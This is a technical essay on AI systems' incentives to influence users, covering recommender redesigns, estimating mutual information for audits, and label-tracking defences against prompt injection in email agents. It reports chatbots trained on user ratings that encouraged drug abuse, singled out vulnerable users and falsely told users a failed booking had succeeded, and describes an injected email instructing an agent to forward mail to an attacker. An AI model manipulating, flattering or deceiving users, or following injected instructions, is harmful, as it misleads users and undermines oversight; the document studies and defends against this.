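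Causal strength misses the assistant that sends the same persuasive message every day, but the newer definition covers it. The definition compares that message with others the assistant could have sent, so the assistant has the incentive if its reward depends on the reader's opinion.

Everitt and colleagues remove the recommender's incentive by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model predicts how many clicks each post would get from a user with the original opinions. No arrow now leads from the changed opinions to the utility. In the example, pandas score 0.66 and cats 0.97, so the recommender shows cats. Training the model on users who have each seen only one post can keep the effects of earlier posts out of the prediction, though the same commenter warns that this leaves much less data.

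### Scoring an action as if opinions had followed a default

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this redesign to agents that act repeatedly. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm by deliberate action). Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a company to rank them. Another is the mechanism that issues an agent's reward, because an agent that alters the mechanism may escape any penalty for doing so.

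Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet.

Their *path-specific objective* gives each action a the score

E[U after action a, with Z as it would have been after a default action]

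Everything that doesn't pass through Z responds to the real action. The designer has to choose the default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of doing so:

| Default | How the designer fills in Z | What this requires | In their recommender test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate how Z would evolve if a trusted policy were acting | A good model of the whole system | Recommendations at random |
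| State baseline | Apply a rule for how Z changes by itself | Knowledge of its natural drift | Each user's favourite topic grows slightly more attractive at every step |
| Fixed state | Keep Z at a recorded value | A measurement of Z, and little expected change | Preferences stay as they began |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. Whichever the designer picks, the default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path from action to utility through Z.

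### The person on the path

A small example shows how the objective changes behaviour. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, which runs beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1 and finishes | Earns 1 and finishes |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and finishes |
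| Barge | Earns 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way, earning 10 in total. The path-specific agent uses the person's present position as the default and scores every plan as if the person stayed on the path. The short way then scores nothing, so the agent walks round and earns 1.

If the person falls in for some other reason, the default changes too, and the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this by giving the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barges by accident, uses the opening, and earns 1.43 on average. They think designers will often want an agent to adapt like this, as long as it doesn't cause the fall on purpose. (Nothing in the objective gives it a reason to pull the person out, either.)

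With these payoffs, barging and then walking round would also score 1, because the score ignores where the person ends up. Unless delay lowers the score, the agent has no reason either to barge or to avoid barging. Armstrong and Gorman point out that such methods often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

A designer could just penalize barging by 11, which would lower the value of the ordinary agent's plan to −1. Path-specific objectives are meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty.

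### Ten types of user and ten types of article

For a test closer to real products, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Twenty environments run in parallel, and small neural networks learn to predict the clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection creates the incentive, because a network does better if its users have become predictable.

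Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then changed the score used to select which networks survive, calculating it as if preferences had followed the default.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three defaults slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. The paper plots the drift as curves but doesn't give a percentage for the reduction. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

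Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing people the same topic again and again. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves the networks to different groups of users at every step, reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but eventually increased it by making the networks more accurate.

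### Influence without an incentive

A recommender can therefore have no incentive to change its users' preferences and still change them. In the panda example, the redesigned recommender shows cats only because the user initially prefers them. If the user initially clicked panda links 55% of the time, it would show pandas, and the user would become a panda enthusiast as before. Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying version, in which the posts that most interest someone with a certain outlook would also radicalise them. The firm's performative power doesn't change either, since users respond to each post as they did before the redesign.

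*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an *impact incentive* to cover such side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable Z if every optimal policy moves Z more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, for whatever reason. A causal diagram allows an impact incentive whenever Z and some utility are both downstream of the decision, even on separate paths. Any recommender whose posts affect both clicks and opinions meets that condition, so the diagram alone can never rule out side effects.

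Carey points out that penalising the distance itself gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, because it gets more reward by keeping them near the baseline. That may be right if the designer wants the recommender to protect users from extremist content creators, but it is wrong if people should be free to discover new interests.

Whether side effects matter depends on how stable the affected state is. One bad example can prove that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues see no general way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. That seems optimistic for a recommender that many people use for hours a day.

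### Two variables that always change together

Armstrong and Gorman object that the redesign can fail to remove even the manipulation it targets. They imagine a mobile game that chooses each beginner's first opponent to sell weapons. The beginner knows that a longsword and an expensive, flashy mace are equally good. After losing to a stronger player with the mace, the beginner overrates it and buys one. The designer therefore rewards the system for the purchases it would predict from the beginner's original ranking of the weapons.

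But a beginner who loses to a mace or a longsword also starts to learn how to use that weapon. To calculate the new reward, the system has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without overrating them. No such player appears in the data, so the records fit equally well whether the ranking or the skill determines the purchase. If the system has learned that skill determines it, replacing the ranking changes none of its predictions, and it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

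If both opponents are equally common, the ranking and the skill share 1 bit of information, the maximum possible. The same difficulty arose with the logs in which the assistant's message never disagreed with the news. In Armstrong and Gorman's first version, the expensive weapon is another sword, so the beginner learns the same skill either way and the redesign works.

More data might include a few players who learned about maces and kept an accurate ranking, but those players could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The system would then plan its treatment of every beginner around that artist.

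In the comments, the researchers who developed the diagrams agreed that a system can influence a variable without an incentive to do so. They had added "instrumental" to their term "control incentive" to make this clearer. The reply was that such influence is more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

If an auditor treated mutual information between the delicate state and the utility as a warning, a recommender would almost always trigger it, because people's opinions affect what they click.

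### What experiments and diagrams leave open

Even unlimited experiments on users can't reveal the path-specific score once an action has effects beyond the next step. Suppose today's posts change how often someone visits the site, and visits affect later clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The score then depends on what a user would click if they visited as often as today's posts cause them to, but had the opinions they would have formed by visiting as often as they would under the default. No user can have both visit histories. Farquhar and colleagues can calculate the score in a simulation because they can run both histories and combine them. With real people, a designer needs further assumptions that no experiment can check.

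The graphical test has its own weakness, since its result can depend on how the inspector draws the system. Carey illustrates this with an example from Paul Christiano. A *Q-learner* learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the inspector draws the whole system as the agent, with the real reward as its utility, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the inspector counts only the final picking step as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same machine, so a developer could pass the audit by redrawing the diagram.

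### Forecasting the drift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict a recommender's influence before deployment. They train a network on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They then estimate how much users would have valued the same items if their preferences had never changed, or had undergone only "natural" shifts, meaning those that would occur under random recommendations.

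They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences. The "short-sighted" recommenders maximise only the immediate score.

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Original preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
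| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned the most engagement by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. The users' eventual choices had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. The penalised versions add the last two columns to the objective as penalties. Unlike a path-specific objective, these penalties leave the original incentive in place and are meant to outweigh it.

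A developer would have to train and evaluate on the learned model of users, and Carroll and colleagues tried this too. The penalised long-term recommender did almost as well as when it trained on the simulated users themselves. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total over the three measures, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The penalised version still scored higher on the learned model. These results all depend on a simulation in which the team made users with certain preferences more predictable, which gave the long-term recommender something to exploit.

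### Language models and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots have the same path in their diagrams if developers train them on users' ratings. A reply affects what the user believes and feels, which affects whether the user presses thumbs-up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug abuse or violence when users wanted support for it. When a booking tool failed, it told users, who couldn't see the error, that the booking had succeeded.

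In the therapy conversations, the team then made only 2% of the users vulnerable, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

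Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which removes the path through the user. Adding safety data to the training mix, up to 75% of the total, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

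Ratings from paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its output. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

The people in these experiments were simulated, but a milder version has since happened in a real product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because this was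 not a controlled experiment, we can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which trains chatbots for a product in use, avoids training them directly on predicted user ratings. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, and to skip it when the model asked a useful clarifying question. The predictions are now only one of several scores used to rank candidate replies. That probably weakens the pressure to flatter, but the ranking still depends partly on how users are likely to react.

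Flattery can also arise without a reward from users. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for a warmer tone raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points when the user stated a belief.

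## A policy trained to hide a variable: estimating mutual information from samples

Most of the bit values in the earlier sections came from probabilities chosen for examples. A developer who wants to penalise mutual information in training has to estimate it from the system's behaviour. Cundy and Ermon (2020) did this in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, training agents to earn reward while their actions revealed as little as possible about a protected variable, such as a person's group membership.

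In one task, an agent delivers goods to a customer who wanders along a line. At each step the agent moves its service centre one place up or down, and it loses reward according to the centre's distance from the customer. The customer belongs to one of two groups, whose members tend to start in different places, so an agent that follows the customer closely reveals the group. Removing the group label from the agent's inputs doesn't prevent this, because the customer's location is strong evidence of the group.

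Let Aₜ be the action at step t and Uₜ the protected variable. Cundy and Ermon look for the highest expected reward at which I(Aₜ;Uₜ) stays below a limit εₜ at every step. In training, the limits become prices, and the agent maximises

E[total reward] − Σ λₜ [I(Aₜ;Uₜ) − εₜ], summed over the steps t

where λₜ is the reward the agent loses for each unit of information at step t.

When the researchers set a high penalty on the first step and none afterwards, the agent made the same first move for both groups, even though this moved it further from one of them. Its next move revealed a lot about the group. Limiting what each step reveals on its own doesn't prevent such leaks either. Suppose an agent's first action is a coin flip and its second is the XOR of that flip and the group label. Each action alone reveals nothing about the label, but anyone who sees both can work out the label.

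The alternative is to penalise the information in the whole trajectory, meaning all the actions and everything else observed along the way. This quantity is at least as large as any per-step one, so a limit on it covers them all. In a version of the delivery task, the trajectory shared about 0.35 nats with the group label when the agent trained with this penalty and about 0.45 without it. (A label with two equally likely values holds 0.69 nats.)

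Even these modest figures are doubtful. With the settings the paper lists, the customer's starting location alone shares about 0.50 nats of information with the group. The agent can't change that location, and the trajectory includes it, so the trajectory should share at least that much with the group for any agent. Either the experiment used other settings or both estimates missed some of the information.

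The per-step penalty worked much better in a task where the agent could stop needing the secret. An assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four servers. The secret is the owner's address, and the server that matches it is the fastest. Without a penalty, the assistant always picks the matching server, and the mutual information between its choices and the address is 1.38 nats, almost the maximum. With the penalty, it spends the first step buying a VPN, which makes every server reasonably fast, and then always uses the same one. The mutual information falls to 0.0047 nats, and the total reward falls from 10 to about 8.1.

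### The wrong direction for a ban on influence

In the delivery and server tasks, the agent can't change the protected variable, so it can lower the penalty only by making its actions reveal less about that variable. This protects confidentiality, but a ban on influence requires integrity, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect the variable. Because mutual information is symmetric, the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. An assistant that sends a petition to readers who already favour the tax receives the same penalty as one that persuaded them to favour it.

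The per-step version can also miss influence because it compares an action with the protected variable at the same moment. If a coin flip decides each morning's message and the reader adopts the message's view a day later, the message is independent of the reader's opinion that day. To detect this influence, a developer would have to compare each message with later opinions, but that would still penalise an assistant that correctly guessed what the reader was going to think anyway.

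### Counting, neighbours and critics

The simplest way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each pair of values occurs and put the frequencies into the formula. Cundy and Ermon did this in the server task. With few samples, the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose two independent fair coins are each flipped once a day for two days. There is a 1 in 4 chance that both coins change between the days. In that case they either match on both days or differ on both days, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true mutual information is 0.

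Estimating mutual information by counting fails when values rarely repeat. If an assistant never sends the same text twice, each message in the log is paired with exactly one opinion. Knowing the message then removes all uncertainty about the opinion in the log, so counting gives the maximum estimate even if nobody read the messages. Shuffling the opinions, as in the permutation test on browsers, would reveal the problem because the shuffled log gives the same estimate.

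For continuous quantities, *nearest-neighbour* methods use the distances between data points. If points that are close in X are also close in Y, X and Y share information. These methods need enough points to fill the space. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) explains why this becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. If the finest detail that matters is a tenth of each variable's range, the number of samples must be well above 10 to the power of the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions, that means well over ten billion samples.

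Neural methods avoid filling the space by training a network, called a *critic*, to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. A real pair is a message and the opinion that went with it, while a shuffled pair combines a message from one day with an opinion from another. In the best-known method, MINE, the critic gives each pair a score T, and

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

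The inequality holds for any critic if the averages are exact, so training can search for the critic that gives the highest value. For example, a fair coin and its perfect copy share ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. If the critic scores matching pairs 2 and mismatched pairs 0, the formula gives 0.57 nats, and raising the matching score to 5 brings the result to 0.69.

A penalty based on a trained network can leave behind information that the network doesn't detect. In another of Cundy and Ermon's tasks, the agent pushed a particle about a plane while hiding one of its coordinates. The penalty used a network that predicted the coordinate from the action, with its predictions restricted to a bell curve. By that network's estimate, the agent reduced the information shared between the action and the coordinate to zero. A second estimator, which didn't have this restriction, showed the information rising again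 later in each run, as the coordinate's distribution became less like a bell curve.

### How many samples it takes to certify a large value

A better critic can't solve the whole problem, because the number of samples also limits the estimate. McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method's lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then with N samples that bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time.

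The idea is easiest to see in their related proof about relative entropy. Let P be the distribution of real pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs, so that the mutual information is D(P‖Q). Suppose a method is given P exactly but only N samples from Q. Now compare Q with a mixture, Q′, which draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. Every pair is at least 1/N times as likely under Q′ as under P, so D(P‖Q′) can't exceed ln N.

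The chance that N samples from the decoy contain no draws from P is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least ¼. When that happens, the samples are indistinguishable from samples of Q. The method therefore reports more than ln N on data from the decoy, where that answer is wrong, at least a quarter as often as it does on data from Q. So a method allowed to be wrong 1% of the time can exceed ln N on Q at most 4% of the time.

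Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) state the same limit in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* for methods that have only N samples from each distribution. Certifying 20 bits this way takes at least 2²⁰ samples, or about a million, and certifying 40 bits takes at least about a trillion. The general limit of 2 ln N + 5 is looser, because N real pairs can be recombined into many more shuffled ones. It would allow 40 bits to be certified from about 86,000 samples. Either way, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the original MINE paper's proof of much faster convergence.

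These limits matter when measuring how much of a long secret an agent has leaked, but they matter less for the reader's view of the tax, which carries at most 1 bit of information. Even a small positive lower bound is enough to prove a breach.

### An event that never appears in the sample

To show that an assistant complies with a ban, an auditor needs an upper bound close to zero, which is harder to establish. Suppose a protected file holds k random bits. An agent's output is normally unrelated to the file, but with probability ε the agent prints all of it. The output and the file therefore share εk bits on average. If ε is one in a million and the file is a megabyte (8 million bits), that average is 8 bits. An auditor who examines a million outputs still has a 37% chance of never seeing the file.

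The decoy argument turns this into a general limit. Compare an agent that leaks nothing with one that prints the k-bit file one time in N. In at least a quarter of audits with N samples, the two produce the same kind of record. An upper bound that is right 95% of the time for every agent must therefore be at least k/N bits in at least 80% of audits of the harmless agent. This minimum grows without limit as k increases. With 1,000 samples, it is 0.01 bits for a ten-bit secret and 8,000 bits for the megabyte file.

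The same numbers apply to influence if the agent chooses k bits and, with probability ε, the protected variable copies them. For a single yes-or-no opinion, k is 1 and the limit is only 1/N bits. But as with the implant that works on one day in a thousand, average influence can be small even if the agent has complete control on one day, such as polling day. This analysis also assumes that the agent behaves the same way during the audit as it does afterwards.

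Collecting more samples is therefore a poor way to protect something large. It is better to reduce k, for example by restricting the agent to a short list of outputs, because the bound then holds however rare the leak is.

### Where estimation works

Guarantees that hold for every distribution may be more than an auditor needs. Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained accurate estimates by assuming that the dependence between two variables has a simple structure. They generated pairs of data points with 500 dimensions each from just ten hidden dimensions, which shared 4 bits. Neural estimators recovered almost exactly 4 bits from as few as 256 samples. (Even the stricter limit, ln N, allows 8 bits from 256 samples, so there is no conflict with the theorem.)

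Their procedure also includes checks that most estimators lack. It stops training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, since after that the critic is memorising its samples. It then repeats the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller parts of the data. If the results change steadily with the size of the parts, it extrapolates to unlimited data and gives a margin of error. Otherwise it reports that it can't give an estimate.

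The conditions are strict. When the same 4 bits were spread over 100 or 500 hidden dimensions, the estimates stayed too low even with about 100,000 samples, because each dimension carried only 0.04 or 0.008 bits, too little to detect. Pairs of distorted images of the same handwritten digit share about 3.3 bits. The procedure estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 such pairs, but it would have underestimated with fewer than about 4,000.

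Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that their estimates never significantly exceeded the true mutual information, which protects scientists from reporting relationships that don't exist. For an auditor checking a ban, an underestimate is the worse mistake, because it lets a harmful system pass. The effect of a message on one opinion may well have a simple structure, but infiltration across a person's whole boundary almost certainly doesn't.

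Foresti, Franzese and colleagues compared the main kinds of estimator in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (July 2026) and found that none was best overall. In one test, they paired photographs of the same kind of object and used a trained network to compress each photograph to 16 numbers. The table gives each estimator's error, in nats, for three true values of mutual information.

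| Estimator | Kind | Truth 0 | Truth 1.0 | Truth 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | Nearest-neighbour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL | Nearest-neighbour | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| MINE | Critic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| InfoNCE | Critic | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | Generative | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| MINDE-J | Generative | 4.06 | 4.14 | 6.50 |

WKL's error equals the true value every time, as it would if the method always returned 0. An auditor using it would have cleared every system. MINDE-J was off by about 4 nats even when the two photographs shared no information, so an auditor using it would have flagged every system. KSG is closely related to WKL, and MINDE-C to MINDE-J, but both did far better on the same data, so an auditor can't choose a method by its family alone.

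Other tests changed the ranking. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation, but they couldn't finish in time on raw images. Critics worked well with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but they failed on the uncompressed photographs and their estimates couldn't reach high values. Generative methods, which learn to model the data itself, worked best for high values and many dimensions, but tended to overestimate when there were few samples.

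Foresti and colleagues trace some failures to mutual information itself. For two variables that follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.999999 gives 6.6 nats and one of 0.9999999 gives 7.7, so a rounding error in the seventh decimal place changes the answer by more than a nat. Another difficult case, close to the agent that occasionally prints a file, is a channel that usually transmits one fixed symbol and only occasionally something informative. The samples vary so much in how informative they are that averages are unreliable even with a good critic.

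### Does measured flow predict the effect of a cut?

Even a good estimate of mutual information measures an association, not the effect of an intervention. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) tested how closely the two agree in small neural networks, where they could measure every signal and cut any connection.

Their networks predicted whether people in US census data had high incomes, and the protected variable was sex. For each neuron, they estimated the conditional mutual information between its activity and the person's sex, given the activity of other neurons in the same layer. They used whichever set of other neurons gave the highest value, so that the measure would also detect information hidden in an XOR. They multiplied this value by the size of a connection's weight to get the flow along that connection.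 They then deleted each connection and recorded how much less the network's output revealed about the person's sex.

Cutting connections with more flow tended to have a larger effect, both here and on artificial data, but the relationship was loose. The team could still use the flows to choose which connections to weaken. On the artificial data, this reduced the output's bias by almost 10 percentage points and its accuracy by 2. In a larger network, with five hidden layers trained on images of digits, the measured flow on a connection was a very poor predictor of the effect of deleting it. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues suggest that no single connection matters much in a network of that size.

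They also give examples in which flow does not predict the effect of deleting a neuron. A neuron can carry plenty of information about sex but have outgoing weights of zero, so deleting it changes nothing. Conversely, a neuron that carries no information about sex can control whether another signal gets through. Suppose it sends a signal W to a neuron that adds W to a signal M, which is 0 or 1 according to sex, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is below −1, the output is always 0. Deleting the source of W sets W to 0, so the output then equals M, although W was independent of sex.

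The measure is thus best used like transfer entropy, for choosing where to experiment. An auditor who inspected only high-flow neurons would not examine the gate.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Because mutual information is hard to estimate, another approach is to measure something easier. Mutual information counts everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, including the contents of an encrypted message. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) count only what a chosen family of predictors can use. They call this quantity *V-information*, where V is the family of predictors, not the reader's opinion.

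Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise, log₂(1/probability), that any predictor in the family achieves when it predicts Y without help, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest when it also sees X. Then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If the family contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be estimated with a guarantee. Suppose the logarithms of the predicted probabilities always lie between −B and B. With N samples, the estimate is then within

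4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true V-information with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here R measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

This guarantee works in both directions, so it gives the auditor the missing upper bound. It is possible because B limits the effect of rare events. Even one that transmits a whole file can change the score by at most 2B, so the amount an unseen event can add is limited. An auditor might want the estimate to be accurate to 0.01 bits, the cap that still allowed a 56% majority. If B is 3 nats, bringing the second term down that far with 95% confidence still takes about 5.5 million samples, before adding anything for R.

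But the auditor loses protection against anything the chosen predictors can't decode. Decrypting a message raises its V-information from close to zero, whereas no processing can raise mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can likewise hold much information but little that is usable. An agent trained against a V-information penalty could satisfy it by moving its influence into a form the predictors can't decode, much as the bell-curve network failed to detect the particle's coordinate.

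V-information is also asymmetric, but its direction is that of prediction rather than influence. A message that merely repeats a reader's old opinion still scores high, so the asymmetry doesn't match a one-way ban on influencing that opinion. Xu and colleagues mention that effects are usually easier to predict from causes than the reverse, and some causal discovery methods rely on this, but a tendency is weak grounds for accusing or clearing a system.

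Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used V-information to study whether listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, had changed in ways that affect AI shoppers. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select each listing. The researchers trained two copies of a smaller model to predict that decision, one with the listing's text and one without. The text held 0.143 bits more usable information about the decision after ChatGPT's release than before, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use. The data are observational, so they don't show that sellers set out to sway AI agents, and more usable information can mean more rejections as well as more sales.

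The method suits this case because the reader is a model, so a family of similar models is a reasonable stand-in. For a human reader, the auditor would need predictors that can pick up everything the person responds to. *Ordered V-information Growth* finds that estimates are too high even for simple families, and that subtracting the value obtained from independent pairs can make them too low for complex ones. The guarantee is also much weaker with large language models because, as Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge, nothing ensures that training finds the best predictor in the family.

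## Language-model agents that track where their data came from

Someone who controls the software around a language model can enforce a ban on influence without estimating mutual information. Most work on this concerns *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads emails or web pages for its user and follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker.

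The agent needs a rule that text from untrusted sources must not influence consequential actions, such as sending emails or money. This is an integrity ban in which the hidden text takes the assistant's role and the agent's action is the protected variable. Developers often filter the model's inputs or train it to resist such text, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that they fail. Asking the user to approve each action is also unreliable. *Flowsh* cites an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

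### Labels, joins and checks

*Label tracking* attaches a label to every piece of data the agent handles. In the simplest version the label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. When a program combines data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as each of them:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

A set of labels ordered so that any two have a join is called a *lattice*, though strictly a lattice also has a matching operation in the other direction, which label tracking doesn't need. Labels for secrets can list the people allowed to read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one file, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a text made from both.

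Before each tool call, a monitor outside the model compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. A consequential call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

This tracking does not measure influence in bits. If it is complete, the label T means that untrusted data had no influence, while U means only that it might have had some. Experiments, by contrast, can prove that an influence exists but not that it is absent. Joins also handle XOR correctly, since the XOR of a trusted and an untrusted coin flip gets the label U even though it shares no information with the untrusted flip alone.

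### One email task, step by step

Suppose the user asks an agent to summarise the top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A basic agent with label tracking proceeds as follows:

1. The user's request is trusted, so the conversation starts with the label T.
2. The agent calls the tool that reads emails. The tool labels their contents U, because anyone can send an email.
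3. The emails enter the conversation, whose label becomes T ⊔ U = U.
4. The model writes a summary and asks to send it. This request inherits the label U, so the monitor blocks it.

The monitor would block the request even if all three emails were harmless. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by storing the emails in a variable and giving the model that plans the task only the variable's name. The planner calls a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to summarise the emails, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable. The planner then outputs a request to send that second variable to the colleague. Because the planner's input never included the text of the emails, its decision to send the message and its choice of recipient are still trusted. Only the text of the message is untrusted, and the policy can allow that.

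Other tasks require the planner to learn something from the emails, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and show the planner only that answer. The policy may then accept the answer because it carries at most 1 bit of untrusted influence. Treating untrusted data as trusted is called *endorsement*, and treating secret data as public is called *declassification*.

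This option has the same weakness as the leakage budgets, because an attacker needs only one bit if the question is whether to pay an invoice. Costa and colleagues left the option out of their main tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a monitor can often see which inputs went into which output. A language model reads its whole context as one sequence, and any part of that context can affect any word the model writes. Developers often mark untrusted passages with delimiters or warnings, but the model's next word still depends on the marked text, as Alpay and Alpay point out in *AgentSecBench* (2026). According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody yet knows how to pass labels through a language model precisely, so a monitor has to give each output the join of all the input labels.

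As a result, a single untrusted web page makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. Researchers call this *label creep*. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in a simulator while varying the number of agents, their connections and their tools. These choices strongly affected how much usefulness the system lost, but no design prevented the loss entirely. The paper concludes that such systems also need declassification.

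### Hiding the data from the planner

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, also uses a planner and a quarantined model. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short Python program. A malicious email can therefore change the value of a variable but not the plan. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function uses these records to allow or deny the call.

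Both systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. The table gives Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases they judged the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
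|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The checks stopped every attack on both agents. With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and this lead roughly doubled with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Many of the remaining failures were intended. In several banking tasks, for example, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

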